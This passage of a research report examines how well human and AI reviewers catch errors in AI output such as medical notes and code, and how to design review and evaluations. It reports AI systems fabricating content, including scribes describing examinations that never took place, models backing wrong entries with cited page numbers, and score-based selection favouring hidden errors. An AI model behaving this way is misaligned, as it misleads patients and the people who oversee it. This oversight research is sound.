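| Present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Found by each reviewer | 72 | 2 | 74 |
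| Found by both | 64.8 | 0.2 | 65 |
| Found by at least one | 79.2 | 3.8 | 83 |
| Missed by both | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 |

The reviewers found 83 errors between them and missed 17, about 16 of which are hard ones. But the estimated total is 74 × 74 / 65, or about 84, which implies that they missed only one. The reviewers agree so often because they both find the easy errors, and we can infer almost nothing from their agreement about the errors neither of them can see. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) describes the general problem that individuals that are easier to catch are overrepresented in the sample.

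The remaining harm depends on whether the harmful errors are the hard ones to find. If each hard error has a harm of 100 and each easy one a harm of 1, the two reviewers have caught 83% of the errors but prevented only 22% of the harm. If those values are swapped, they have prevented 99% of it. The counts that go into the formula are the same in both cases.

Applying the formula to severe errors alone doesn't help much if they are all hard to find. Each reviewer would find about two of the 20, usually with none in common, so the formula would divide by zero. A standard correction, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1)-1$, avoids this but gives an estimate of only eight.

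More reviewers help somewhat. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four as the minimum for a suitable estimate. Four reviewers like these would find about 87 of the 100 errors. About six of those would be found by only one reviewer, which suggests there may be other errors that nobody found. The four would still miss 13 errors, nearly all of them hard to catch.

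Adding one reviewer who tends to miss different errors would help more than adding three who tend to miss the same ones. Suppose the second person catches 90% of the 20 errors that the first finds hard, but only 10% of the other 80. Together they find 91 errors, eight more than the original pair, even though the second reviewer finds only 26 alone. The formula is still wrong, now overestimating the total at about 214, but an overestimate would prompt people to keep looking. A hospital might make its reviewers less likely to miss the same errors by having one person read the note and another start from the recording.

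### How the three views change the plan

Reviewers who catch 70% of all errors could catch 25%, 70% or 97% of the severe ones, depending on how severity affects detection. The lower this share is, the more outputs they have to review without finding a severe error before the upper bound on the rate of severe errors falls to 0.1%.

| Effect of severity | Severe errors caught | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
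| Severe errors are harder to catch | 25% | 12,000 |
| Severity makes no difference | 70% | 4,300 |
| Severe errors are easier to catch | 97% | 3,100 |

Someone who expects severe errors to be harder to catch should put more of the budget into thorough checks. The bound depends on $n$ times $d$, so tripling the catch rate has the same effect on it as tripling the sample. If a checklist raises detection from 25% to 75%, as the radiotherapy checklist did for errors in normalisation, it is worth using in a sample even if it doubles the time per output. Sending high-stakes outputs to ordinary reviewers would achieve much less, since they would still miss three-quarters of the severe errors.

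If severe errors are easier to catch, ordinary review of high-stakes outputs already prevents most of the harm. A manager can then use the overall catch rate in the formula as a conservative estimate of the catch rate for severe errors. The money saved on slower checks could be spent on reviewing more outputs.

Someone who expects no general rule shouldn't use one catch rate for all severe errors or carry it over from one task to another. A quick read may be enough to find absurd drug doses, while finding missing allergies requires a comparison with the recording. This approach needs a separate sample to estimate the catch rate for each kind of error, which makes it the most expensive to set up. It is also the safest choice for an organisation that doesn't yet know which view is right, provided it can afford samples large enough to be informative.

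### When to limit a use instead of sampling it

Sampling prevents little harm by itself. If people review 5% of outputs and catch half of the errors in them, 97.5% of all errors still get through. Sampling mainly helps people decide whether to keep using the AI, so they need the results before too much damage is done.

Reviewing a random sample of outputs may not reveal very rare errors. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) notes that a failure affecting one input in 10,000 may take many thousands of runs to appear once. To show that severe errors affect no more than one output in 10,000, reviewers who catch every error would need to check 30,000 outputs without finding a severe one. If they caught only 25% of severe errors, they would need to check 120,000. A clinic that produces 5,000 notes a year would take 24 years to produce that many, and its supplier would replace the AI model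 long before then.

The volume of AI output can also grow faster than people's capacity to review it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, analyses fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent applications, court filings and scientific papers. Careful review is possible only if

$$V \times L \le C$$

where $V$ is the number of outputs, $L$ the time needed to review each one properly and $C$ the reviewers' total time. When the workload exceeds capacity, reviewers have to skip some outputs or rush. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that these patents are less often valid.

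An institution may not notice that reviewers are catching a smaller share of errors, because it sees only the errors they catch. In a hypothetical example, 2% of 1,000 outputs contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so they catch 12 and miss 8. If the number of outputs doubles and the same staff catch only 30% of the errors, they still catch 12 but miss 28.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the workload keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, doubling a fixed review capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. Naito proposes limiting how much work enters review by capping reviewers' hours and each person's submissions. This would keep review careful, but submissions over the limits would have to wait, and the queue could grow indefinitely. In simulations with assumed parameters, the full proposal delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers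 alone. The advantage mostly disappeared if people learned within about six years to get around the part of the scheme that prices long and complex submissions. Naito doesn't apply the argument to a hospital with a fixed staff, where the number of patients limits the volume.

Even with enough reviewers, a use may not be worth its risk. Meletis and colleagues describe weighing the cost of surveillance against the expected cost of error, which is the chance of missing an infection multiplied by the damage that would follow. Suppose an AI draft saves $5 of staff time, and one draft in 1,000 contains a severe error that would cost $20,000. The expected loss is $20 per draft without review. If people review every draft, it depends on how many of the severe errors they catch:

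| Severe errors caught | Expected loss per draft after review | Left from the $5 to pay for review |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $15.00 | Nothing |
| 70% | $6.00 | Nothing |
| 97% | $0.60 | $4.40 |

If reviewers catch only 25% or 70% of severe errors, the organisation loses money on every draft, and a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the loss. It should stop using the drafts until the AI system makes fewer severe errors or people can catch more of them. If reviewers catch 97%, continuing to use the drafts makes sense as long as a review costs less than $4.40.

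The organisation may still be able to use the tool for part of each note. If most of the severe errors are in drug lists, doctors could write the lists themselves and let the AI system draft the rest. This would work even if nobody could spot a wrong dose by reading the note.

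## Training reviewers and organising their work

An organisation that keeps using AI drafts can also try to help its reviewers catch more errors. How much harm this prevents depends on which errors they start to catch. In the earlier set of 100 errors, where reviewers catch 75% of the 90 minor errors and 25% of the ten severe ones, 772.5 units of harm get through. Training that raised the catch rate for minor errors by 15 percentage points would prevent 13.5 of those units, while the same improvement for severe errors would prevent 150.

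A remedy might also help reviewers catch more errors only because they flag more of everything, or it might use up the time the AI was supposed to save. Few trials measure all of these effects, and fewer report severe errors separately.

### Training courses

The BMJ reviewers who found roughly 30% of the planted major errors were in a randomised trial of training, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). Each received a full-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Both courses covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. The reviewers assessed one faulty paper before the training, a second two to three months after it, and a third about six months later.

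| Group | Major errors found in the second paper, out of nine | Major errors found in the third paper, out of nine | Recommended rejecting the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more major error than untrained ones but still missed two-thirds of the major errors. By the third paper, the advantage had shrunk to about half an error and was no longer statistically significant. It shrank because the untrained group improved, perhaps through practice or because the third paper's errors were easier to find. The trained reviewers did not get worse, so the trial doesn't show that people forgot what they had learned.

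Including the minor errors in the count made no difference to the results, so there is no sign that training helped with major errors in particular. All three papers deserved rejection, so the trial couldn't measure false alarms properly, and a course that only made reviewers harsher might have produced similar numbers.

Trained reviewers spent only slightly longer on a paper, an average of 117 minutes compared with 109 for untrained reviewers, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pooled this trial with three others. It found no overall effect on the quality of reviews, though the results varied a lot between trials. Longer support doesn't seem to work much better. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012), new reviewers had a senior mentor for their first three papers, but their later reviews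 were no better than those of other newcomers.

Reviewers could learn where a particular model tends to fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), such lessons made people better at predicting a language model's failures in 10 subjects but worse in four. A reviewer who has learned the wrong lesson may skip the dangerous parts of a draft.

### Practice on planted errors

Airport screeners get practice during their ordinary work. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, bomb or other weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports the weapon, the system immediately reveals that it was fictional. Real weapons are rare, so this gives screeners more practice and feedback than they would otherwise get. Employers can also measure what share of the added weapons each screener catches. Under European Union rules, screeners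 at many airports who fall below a minimum catch rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

Evidence on whether this helps screeners find real weapons is limited, partly because the performance data are secret. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T, and the students got no feedback on them. In one condition, Becker and colleagues added 50 displays with feedback, either all together halfway through or scattered among the others.

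Both arrangements helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, by similar amounts. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no T, and they had to search one extra display for every five ordinary ones. Threat image projection mostly avoids these extra searches because the fictional weapon appears in a bag that the screener has to inspect anyway.

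These results are better than those of Wolfe's earlier experiment, where bursts of frequent targets also raised false alarms. But a T among Ls is so easy to recognise that false alarms had little room to rise. The simulated breast screening in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* was harder, and adding targets raised sensitivity no more than having two people screen each image. The benefit of a burst may also be short-lived. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, it protected people "at least for a while".

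The most useful result for severe errors comes from an experiment in which people searched for two letters, T and O. When every planted target was the same letter, participants found more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that this happened because people tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often.

If a hospital plants wrong doses and missing allergies in its practice material instead of spelling mistakes, practice should raise the catch rate for severe errors in particular. But the hospital has to know which severe errors to expect. Practice on wrong doses might not help reviewers catch an invented diagnosis, and it could draw their attention to the drug list at the expense of everything else. In the two-letter experiment, detection of the unplanted letter didn't fall significantly, which is mildly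 reassuring, but the task was to search for simple shapes, and a category such as "wrong dose" may work differently.

Another approach is to teach people what normal items look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports better sensitivity after training with no weapons to find. Such training might help reviewers catch AI errors that nobody can predict, but it would need testing on text.

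### When to give feedback

Feedback on every item can make reviewers miss more of the rare errors. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), a conference study, compared blocks in which 80% or 20% of displays contained a T. The 106 people who got feedback after each display missed a larger share of the Ts when Ts were rarer, and stopped searching sooner. In a second experiment, 98 people got no feedback, and their miss rate didn't change reliably, but they raised more false alarms when Ts were rarer.

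People get feedback only during bursts, when targets are frequent, so they don't learn from it that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people take the burst as a guide to how common targets are in the rest of the task. An organisation that plants errors should therefore reveal each one after the reviewer has finished with the item, without confirming every correct approval.

In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, planted targets helped people find more letters even without feedback, but only the letter planted more often. With feedback, people also found more of the letter planted less often. The planted errors that reviewers miss are probably the most important to reveal, since reviewers won't otherwise know they were there.

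People may need feedback even when they notice errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), false claims persuaded participants less easily than true ones did, but without feedback, participants ended up trusting a misleading assistant as much as others trusted a helpful one.

### Risks of planting errors

Reviewers tested with planted errors can learn to spot signs of planting instead of the errors themselves. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 images with fictional weapons from one European airport. About 34% of such images looked wrong. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it was where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These flaws affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners at this airport found 88% of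 the fictional weapons, which may overstate how many real ones they would find.

Planted errors in text could be just as artificial. If a hospital's planted doses are always ten times too high, reviewers will get good at finding absurd doses but may look no harder for plausible but wrong ones. Severe errors that the same AI system has actually made, taken from audits or incident reports, would make better practice material, though they would still leave out the kinds that nobody has found yet.

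A planted error could also reach a real user. At an airport, the planted weapon exists only on the screen, so missing it endangers no passengers, but a wrong dose planted in a live medical note could injure someone. The reviewer can't be relied on to remove it, since the reviewer in the London case noticed a false diagnosis and still saved the wrong version. The software should plant the error in a copy, keep the original, and block release until it has removed the planted text, whether or not the reviewer found it. Even then, a doctor might read the false dose and mention it to the patient before the system reveals it. Practising on closed cases avoids that risk but takes extra time.

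Planting errors may also put people off a useful tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people AI-made diagrams with error rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI. Reviewers therefore need to know afterwards which errors were planted, so they don't blame the AI for them.

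### Giving reviewers specific things to check

A reviewer who is asked whether a draft "looks right" has to work out what could be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people use an AI coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a silent defect. Before they started, participants learned that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code.

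In one task, the billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example provided didn't necessarily reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should then have been zero. The figures below cover all 71 usable attempts at tasks with a silent defect.

| What the participant checked | Attempts | Defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A risk specific to the task | 40 | 26 (65%) |
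| Anything else, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its code | 31 | 2 (6%) |

This doesn't prove that specific checks caused the difference, because better programmers may have chosen better checks. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They couldn't rely on their own confidence to tell when to keep looking, since they rated it at least 4 out of 5 in 79% of the attempts where they missed a defect.

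After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. About nine in ten did some extra checking in both rounds, so the improvement seems to have come from better checks. The study had no control group, so practice may account for part of the gain.

The effect of a shock may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 50% of silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 9% when one correct task came in between. The 9% figure comes from 11 attempts by six people. If the result holds, it is a reason to plant errors throughout the working week rather than rely on an annual course.

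Open requests can also produce false alarms. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), all six AI models asked to review statistical claims "for any statistical issues" criticised every valid claim. Human reviewers are much better than that, but *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 18% of the concrete criticisms in reviews for a machine learning conference were clearly wrong, judging by the paper under review. It also estimates that a single reviewer raises only about 6% of the issues a large pool of reviewers would eventually raise.

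Liu and colleagues used past reviews to build a checklist of questions that an AI model can answer from the paper. In a study with 20 people, those answers cut the error in ranking papers from 0.48 to 0.22, measured against the conference's own ranking. This shows that people agreed more with the conference, but not that they caught more errors. Liu and colleagues also split error into bias and variance, as Hägele and colleagues did, to explain how a checklist can do harm.

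Review results vary by chance, depending on who reviews a paper and what they happen to notice. A shared checklist reduces this variance but may add bias by drawing everyone's attention away from whatever it omits. Someone looks for a severe error every time if it is on the list, but reviewers may be less likely to find an unlisted one than they were without a list.

A checklist that tries to cover everything can miss more than a short one. An AI model found 97% of a set of points that human reviewers had raised when it used a list of 50 items, but 22% when it used 6,000 narrower items. A hospital would probably do better with a short list of the errors that could hurt patients most, written as questions that make the reviewer look outside the draft. For example, "Which allergies did the patient mention, and are they all in the note?" can expose an omission that a reviewer might miss if asked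 "Is anything wrong with this note?" Reviewers should also keep some time for open reading, to look for errors that nobody thought to list.

### Showing sources

Putting the source next to each claim makes checking faster, and it could also help reviewers catch more errors. In Lijo's model of checking time, the share of outputs with a missed error is proportional to $\kappa$, the average time it takes to find an error. In his example, with an error rate of 5%, if sources halve $\kappa$ from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time falls from 8.9 minutes to 6.2 and the share of errors missed falls from 17% to 8%.

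The benefit depends on people reading the sources and on the sources being real. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of data from published documents and asked an AI model to check it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers in support of them. A reviewer who saw the page number but didn't open the page would have been more confident in a false entry.

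Showing the relevant passage is safer than giving a page number, but highlighting alone may not help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online workers on teaching decisions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and online workers 76%. Both groups did better with no AI suggestion. Inline highlighting had no notable effect on this over-reliance. Sources also do little to help reviewers catch omissions, because a note that leaves out an allergy contains no claim about it that could be linked to a source.

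### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, then saw an AI estimate. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, whether that made their answer better or worse. The AI's influence seemed stronger under time pressure.

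When experts move halfway toward the AI's answer, they do the most damage when the AI is most wrong. If an expert correctly estimates 30% and the AI estimates 40%, the final answer is off by 5 points. If the AI estimates 70%, the final answer is off by 20. If the software records the expert's first answer, it can compare that with the AI's and send any large disagreement to another person, so that catching a big error no longer depends on the expert keeping their first answer. The comparison won't reveal an error if the expert was wrong in the same direction as the AI.

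People don't always change their judgments that much, and the experts in *EduPanel* rarely revised their first ratings. A milder version of the remedy asks people questions that prompt reflection instead of having them commit to an answer. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested such questions, and users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

Making an independent judgement takes nearly as much time as doing the task without AI, so it makes most sense for a few high-stakes items. A doctor could list a patient's drugs and allergies before opening the AI's note, then let the software compare that list with the note. If the doctor remembers an allergy that the note omits, this check could catch the omission as easily as a wrong dose.

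### AI second readers

A second human reader roughly doubles the cost of review. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe experiments in which people missed fewer rare targets when two of them read the same images, or when different people looked for different kinds of target. Becker and colleagues, however, cite conflicting results on double reading. An AI second reader is far cheaper. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors, and the best system caught 71 of them for about $0.30 a paper.

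AI reviewers can point out errors that a person overlooked, and the person can reject the AI's false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by McAleese and others in which AI critics caught more bugs in code than people working alone. The critics also invented bugs, but people working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critics did alone.

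Results from scientific peer review are similar. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of published papers. AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer, but their points were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. In a pilot at a large AI conference (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026), respondents rated AI reviews as better at finding technical errors but more likely to overemphasise minor issues. About half agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

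Minor comments take time to check and can make a severe one easier to miss. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments, about 51 on each of the ten papers. At two minutes per comment, a person would need about 102 minutes to check one paper's comments, nearly as long as the BMJ reviewers spent on a whole paper. Many of the other comments may have been right, since the papers had flaws of their own, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms. According to *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), asking an AI reader to verify specific details takes little effort and should be the default, though it isn't a complete solution.

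The number of errors found also depends on the choice of system. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, two open-weight models built to review machine learning papers found less than 3% of the planted errors, even in their own field, while the best systems found around 80%. Results can also differ between runs of the same review method. Three runs in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found 56, 37 and 29 errors.

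### Errors that AI systems share

Using several AI readers helps if they miss different errors. Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models accept the same false claim, which they call false agreement. If the models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes, the rate of false agreement is

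$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept the same false claim only 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Choosing the second model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the rate to 8.2%. But if that model accepts 25% of false claims, the rate is 9.5% and most of the benefit is lost.

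Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open-weight models, testing both the models' written answers and classifiers that read their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly. In the written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. That share would be lower in drafts with few false claims, but agreement between models is still weak evidence of correctness. The models judged short, prewritten factual claims, and Gorbett and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated when one model checks another's output.

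AI reviewers can also share a gap in knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in short programs. An AI reviewer found every ordinary bug in every run. Other bugs broke an unwritten convention of the field, such as how to calculate an insurance premium, and its detection rate for those ranged from 0% to 100%. For one interest-rate program, all five reviews raised a plausible but unrelated concern and declared the calculation correct. A second AI reviewer might well make the same mistake. People who know the field can write down such conventions for the AI or check the code against them personally.

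How much an AI reader reduces harm depends on which errors it shares with the author and the human reviewer. Suppose the reviewer in the 100-error example gets one of two AI readers and corrects every error it finds. Within each level of severity, whether either AI reader misses an error is independent of whether the reviewer misses it.

| AI reader | Overall catch rate with the human reviewer | Residual harm |
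|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 772.5 |
| Catches 50% of minor and 50% of severe errors | 85% | 386 |
| Catches 80% of minor and 20% of severe errors | 89.5% | 604.5 |

The third row has the highest overall catch rate but leaves over 50% more harm than the second, so an organisation that picked its AI reader by total errors caught would choose the worse one.

Reviewers also have to act on the errors the AI finds. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of benefit payments, combined review brought 26 jurisdictions below the target when reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors flagged, and 24 when they corrected 60%. A similar drop in the AI's detection rate had a slightly smaller effect, with 25 jurisdictions brought below the target.

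An AI reader that reports no problems might make the human reviewer less careful, much as some programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study took passing checks as proof that the code was correct. If the AI reader in the table's last row lowered the reviewer's own catch rate for severe errors from 25% to 5%, residual harm would rise to 764.5, almost as high as with no AI reader. Reviewers could reduce this risk by checking the high-stakes parts of a draft before they see the AI's comments.

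## Designing evaluations that count missed harm

An organisation can evaluate an AI system, the people who review its output, or the two together. To evaluate the system, auditors look for errors in unreviewed drafts and grade the harm each could do. To evaluate the reviewers, researchers plant errors and measure the reviewers' catch rate and false alarm rate. To evaluate the two together, auditors examine drafts after ordinary review and count the remaining errors, including any the reviewers added.

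Patients and customers are exposed to the errors that remain after review, so the evaluation that matters most to them tests the AI and its reviewers together. Separate tests can't replace it unless the reviewers were tested on errors from the same AI system. Reviewers who catch 70% of one AI scribe's errors might catch only 40% of another's.

### Errors that graders miss

Many published error rates come from people who read AI output and mark what is wrong. If a share $q$ of outputs contain an error, and graders mark a share $d$ of these and a share $f$ of the correct outputs, the measured error rate is

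$$qd + (1-q)f$$

A lower $d$ makes the system look better. Suppose a hospital tries two scribes on 1,000 consultations each, and its doctors grade the notes without raising any false alarms.

| | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an error | 100 | 120 |
| Share of these the doctors notice | 70% | 40% |
| Measured error rate | 7% | 4.8% |
| Faulty notes the doctors miss | 30 | 72 |

The hospital would choose scribe B, which makes more errors and leaves more than twice as many unnoticed. A developer who uses such a score to choose each new version of a model will tend to select for hidden errors, much as training on human approval can.

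In the pilot study, 31 physicians rated their own AI-drafted notes and found no significant errors in 94.7% of the 356 notes (Medical Economics, 2026), but that figure counts only the errors they noticed. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught about a third of the errors in AI-drafted replies. If the pilot's physicians caught errors at the same rate, with no false alarms, about 16% of the notes had a significant error, not 5.3%. They had been at the consultations and may have caught more, so the 16% only illustrates how much the result depends on $d$.

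### Faulty answer keys

Researchers can rely less on graders' alertness if they compare each draft with an answer key. Public collections of medical consultations include clinicians' notes, which researchers usually use as the answer key for scoring AI-written notes. In their August 2026 study of AI judges, Fox and colleagues checked 98 of these reference notes against transcripts of the same consultations, without penalising valid paraphrases. All 98 contained material discrepancies, with an average of 10.7 in the 53 British notes and 7.1 in the 45 American ones.

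The British notes had 1,030 discrepancies, including minor ones. Of these, 345 were critical and 56% were missing facts. Some notes recorded a doctor's guess, such as "i think you've got a little contusion", as a definite diagnosis.

If the reference note leaves out a patient's allergy, an AI scribe that correctly records it could lose marks for inventing it, while one that also leaves it out could get full marks. Scoring against such a note can't reveal errors that clinicians and AI systems share, and clinicians who review the AI's notes may well miss them too.

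A discrepancy between a consultation note and the transcript isn't always a mistake. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), evaluators found, on average, more than one incorrect statement and almost four omissions per human-written note. A lead clinician checked two of the notes, agreed that one had two incorrect statements, and found nothing wrong with the other. One of the disputed words was "bilious", which the patient never said but the doctor may have used out of habit. A doctor might also record something they saw but didn't say aloud, so a transcript isn't a perfect answer key.

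Fox and colleagues built their own answer key by having AI models list the facts in each transcript. On 27 consultations that the researchers had written, the models recovered 646 of the 650 facts on lists made by people. But the models' lists were longer, so a good, concise note could fail to match them. The researchers also used the models' lists to repair the 98 reference notes, but 17 still failed the strictest check.

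### When an automated reviewer finds more

In their audit of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues describe a preprint by Bergman and others, from a company that sells a scribe. It covers 385 consultations in five countries. Unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Bergman and others chose methods of very different sensitivity to put limits on the error rate instead of giving a single figure.

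If all the automated findings were real, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes. If the clinicians found every faulty note, the automated reviewer wrongly flagged roughly 19% of the sound notes, and about three-quarters of its flags were false alarms. The true rate of faulty notes could lie between the clinicians' figure and the automated reviewer's 24.4%, or above 24.4% if both methods missed some errors.

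The audit suggests that many automated findings are real. For example, two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. One note described examining a rash, although the clinician had said aloud that they couldn't examine the patient. Two clinicians, one independent of the study, judged samples of the errors that AI models had proposed. They found that 32 of the 33 errors the study's AI panel had accepted were genuine, as were all 13 it had rejected.

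But the samples included no claims known to be false, so they don't show how readily the clinicians would have rejected one. People who see a specific claim next to its evidence may tend to agree with it. The 13 rejected errors were also among those the AI models had rated as important.

The clinicians' answers also depended on the question. In another session, one of them reviewed ten omissions that the panel had rejected and gave a verdict on eight. The clinician didn't think the panel had been wrong to reject any of those eight. Evidently, a doctor can see a flaw in a note and still think an audit needn't count it. In a sample of the notes, the share with at least one error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard applied. The gap between 6.2% and 24.4% could be a mixture of missed errors, false alarms and different standards.

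The gap matters for safety only if some of the extra findings are severe. If they are mostly wrong dates, the clinicians missed little of importance. To find out, researchers could mix the clinicians' findings, the automated ones and some invented false ones. Other clinicians, not told where each finding came from, could then judge whether it is real and how much harm the error could do.

### Measuring what a checker misses

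Researchers who review a checker's findings learn how many are real, but not how many errors it missed. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured both for a checker that used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in published AI papers. Members of the team reviewed all 316 mistakes the checker reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%).

To estimate the checker's catch rate, or recall, the team took five papers that its members had helped write, made three copies of each, and planted six errors in every copy, for 90 in all. Over three runs, the checker found an average of 60.0% of the planted errors. It did best on mathematics and formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

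The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published papers. Multiplying by 0.832 to remove false alarms and dividing by 0.6 to allow for misses gives about 6.5 real mistakes per paper. This correction is rough because the planted errors may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the 60 papers all had at least one reported mistake that the checker considered potentially substantive.

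The reported number of mistakes per paper at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Papers may have become less accurate, but some of the rise could also come from the checker working better on newer papers, and a test on five altered papers is too small to rule that out.

Bianchi and colleagues reported recall by type of error but not by severity. Human reviewers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. The checker had found all 86 but labelled 24 of them as minor. An evaluation that relied on the checker's labels would therefore have counted 28% of the potentially substantive mistakes as minor. To measure recall by severity, researchers would need to grade the planted errors before running the checker.

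### What to report

An evaluation of review should give:

- the prevalence of errors at each level of severity before review
- the catch rate at each level, with the number of errors behind it
- the false alarm rate on correct output
- the residual harm, and how much weight each level of severity received
- who graded severity, by what criteria, and whether they did so before the test.

A single accuracy score shows almost nothing about how much harm reviewers miss. In the invented example below, reviewers check 1,000 drafts from each of two AI systems. Each draft has at most one error, and a false alarm takes up time but doesn't introduce an error into a correct draft. A minor error has a potential harm of 1, and a severe error has a potential harm of 100.

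| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before review | 90% | 92% |
| Minor errors caught | 56 of 95 (59%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Severe errors caught | 4 of 5 (80%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| False alarms | 18 of 900 (2%) | 92 of 920 (10%) |
| Correct after review | 96% | 96% |
| Residual harm | 139 | 1,327 |

System B is more accurate than System A before review and equally accurate afterwards, but the errors that remain cause nearly ten times as much harm. The overall catch rates, 60% and 50%, barely reflect this difference.

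Counts matter as well as percentages. With only five severe errors from system A, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate on severe errors runs from about 38% to 96%. The weights are a judgement. If a severe error counted for 10 instead of 100, residual harm would be 49 for system A and 157 for system B. Their order would be the same but the gap would be much smaller, so a report should show the result under several plausible weights.

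Evaluations should be equally open about how they grade severity. A physician on Fox's team regraded 20 errors from the scribe audit using the study's written criteria. Sixteen grades matched the originals, and four were higher. If a minor error counts as 1 unit of harm and a severe error as 100, regrading one missed error from minor to severe adds 99 units.

### An experiment that could test the hypothesis

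Severe errors might be hard to catch because they are severe, because they look ordinary or because they are rare. Researchers can separate these explanations by varying all three independently, in what statisticians call a factorial experiment. For doctors who review AI-written notes, the planted errors might look like this:

| | Looks ordinary | Looks odd |
|---|---|---|
| Little potential harm | A cough that began on Monday now begins on Tuesday | A teacher's job is now "teapot" |
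| Serious potential harm | A 3 mg dose of warfarin is now 5 mg | A 3 mg dose of warfarin is now 300 mg |

One panel of doctors would grade each error's potential harm. A different panel would see only the draft and rate how odd the error looks. Both would finish before any reviewer took part.

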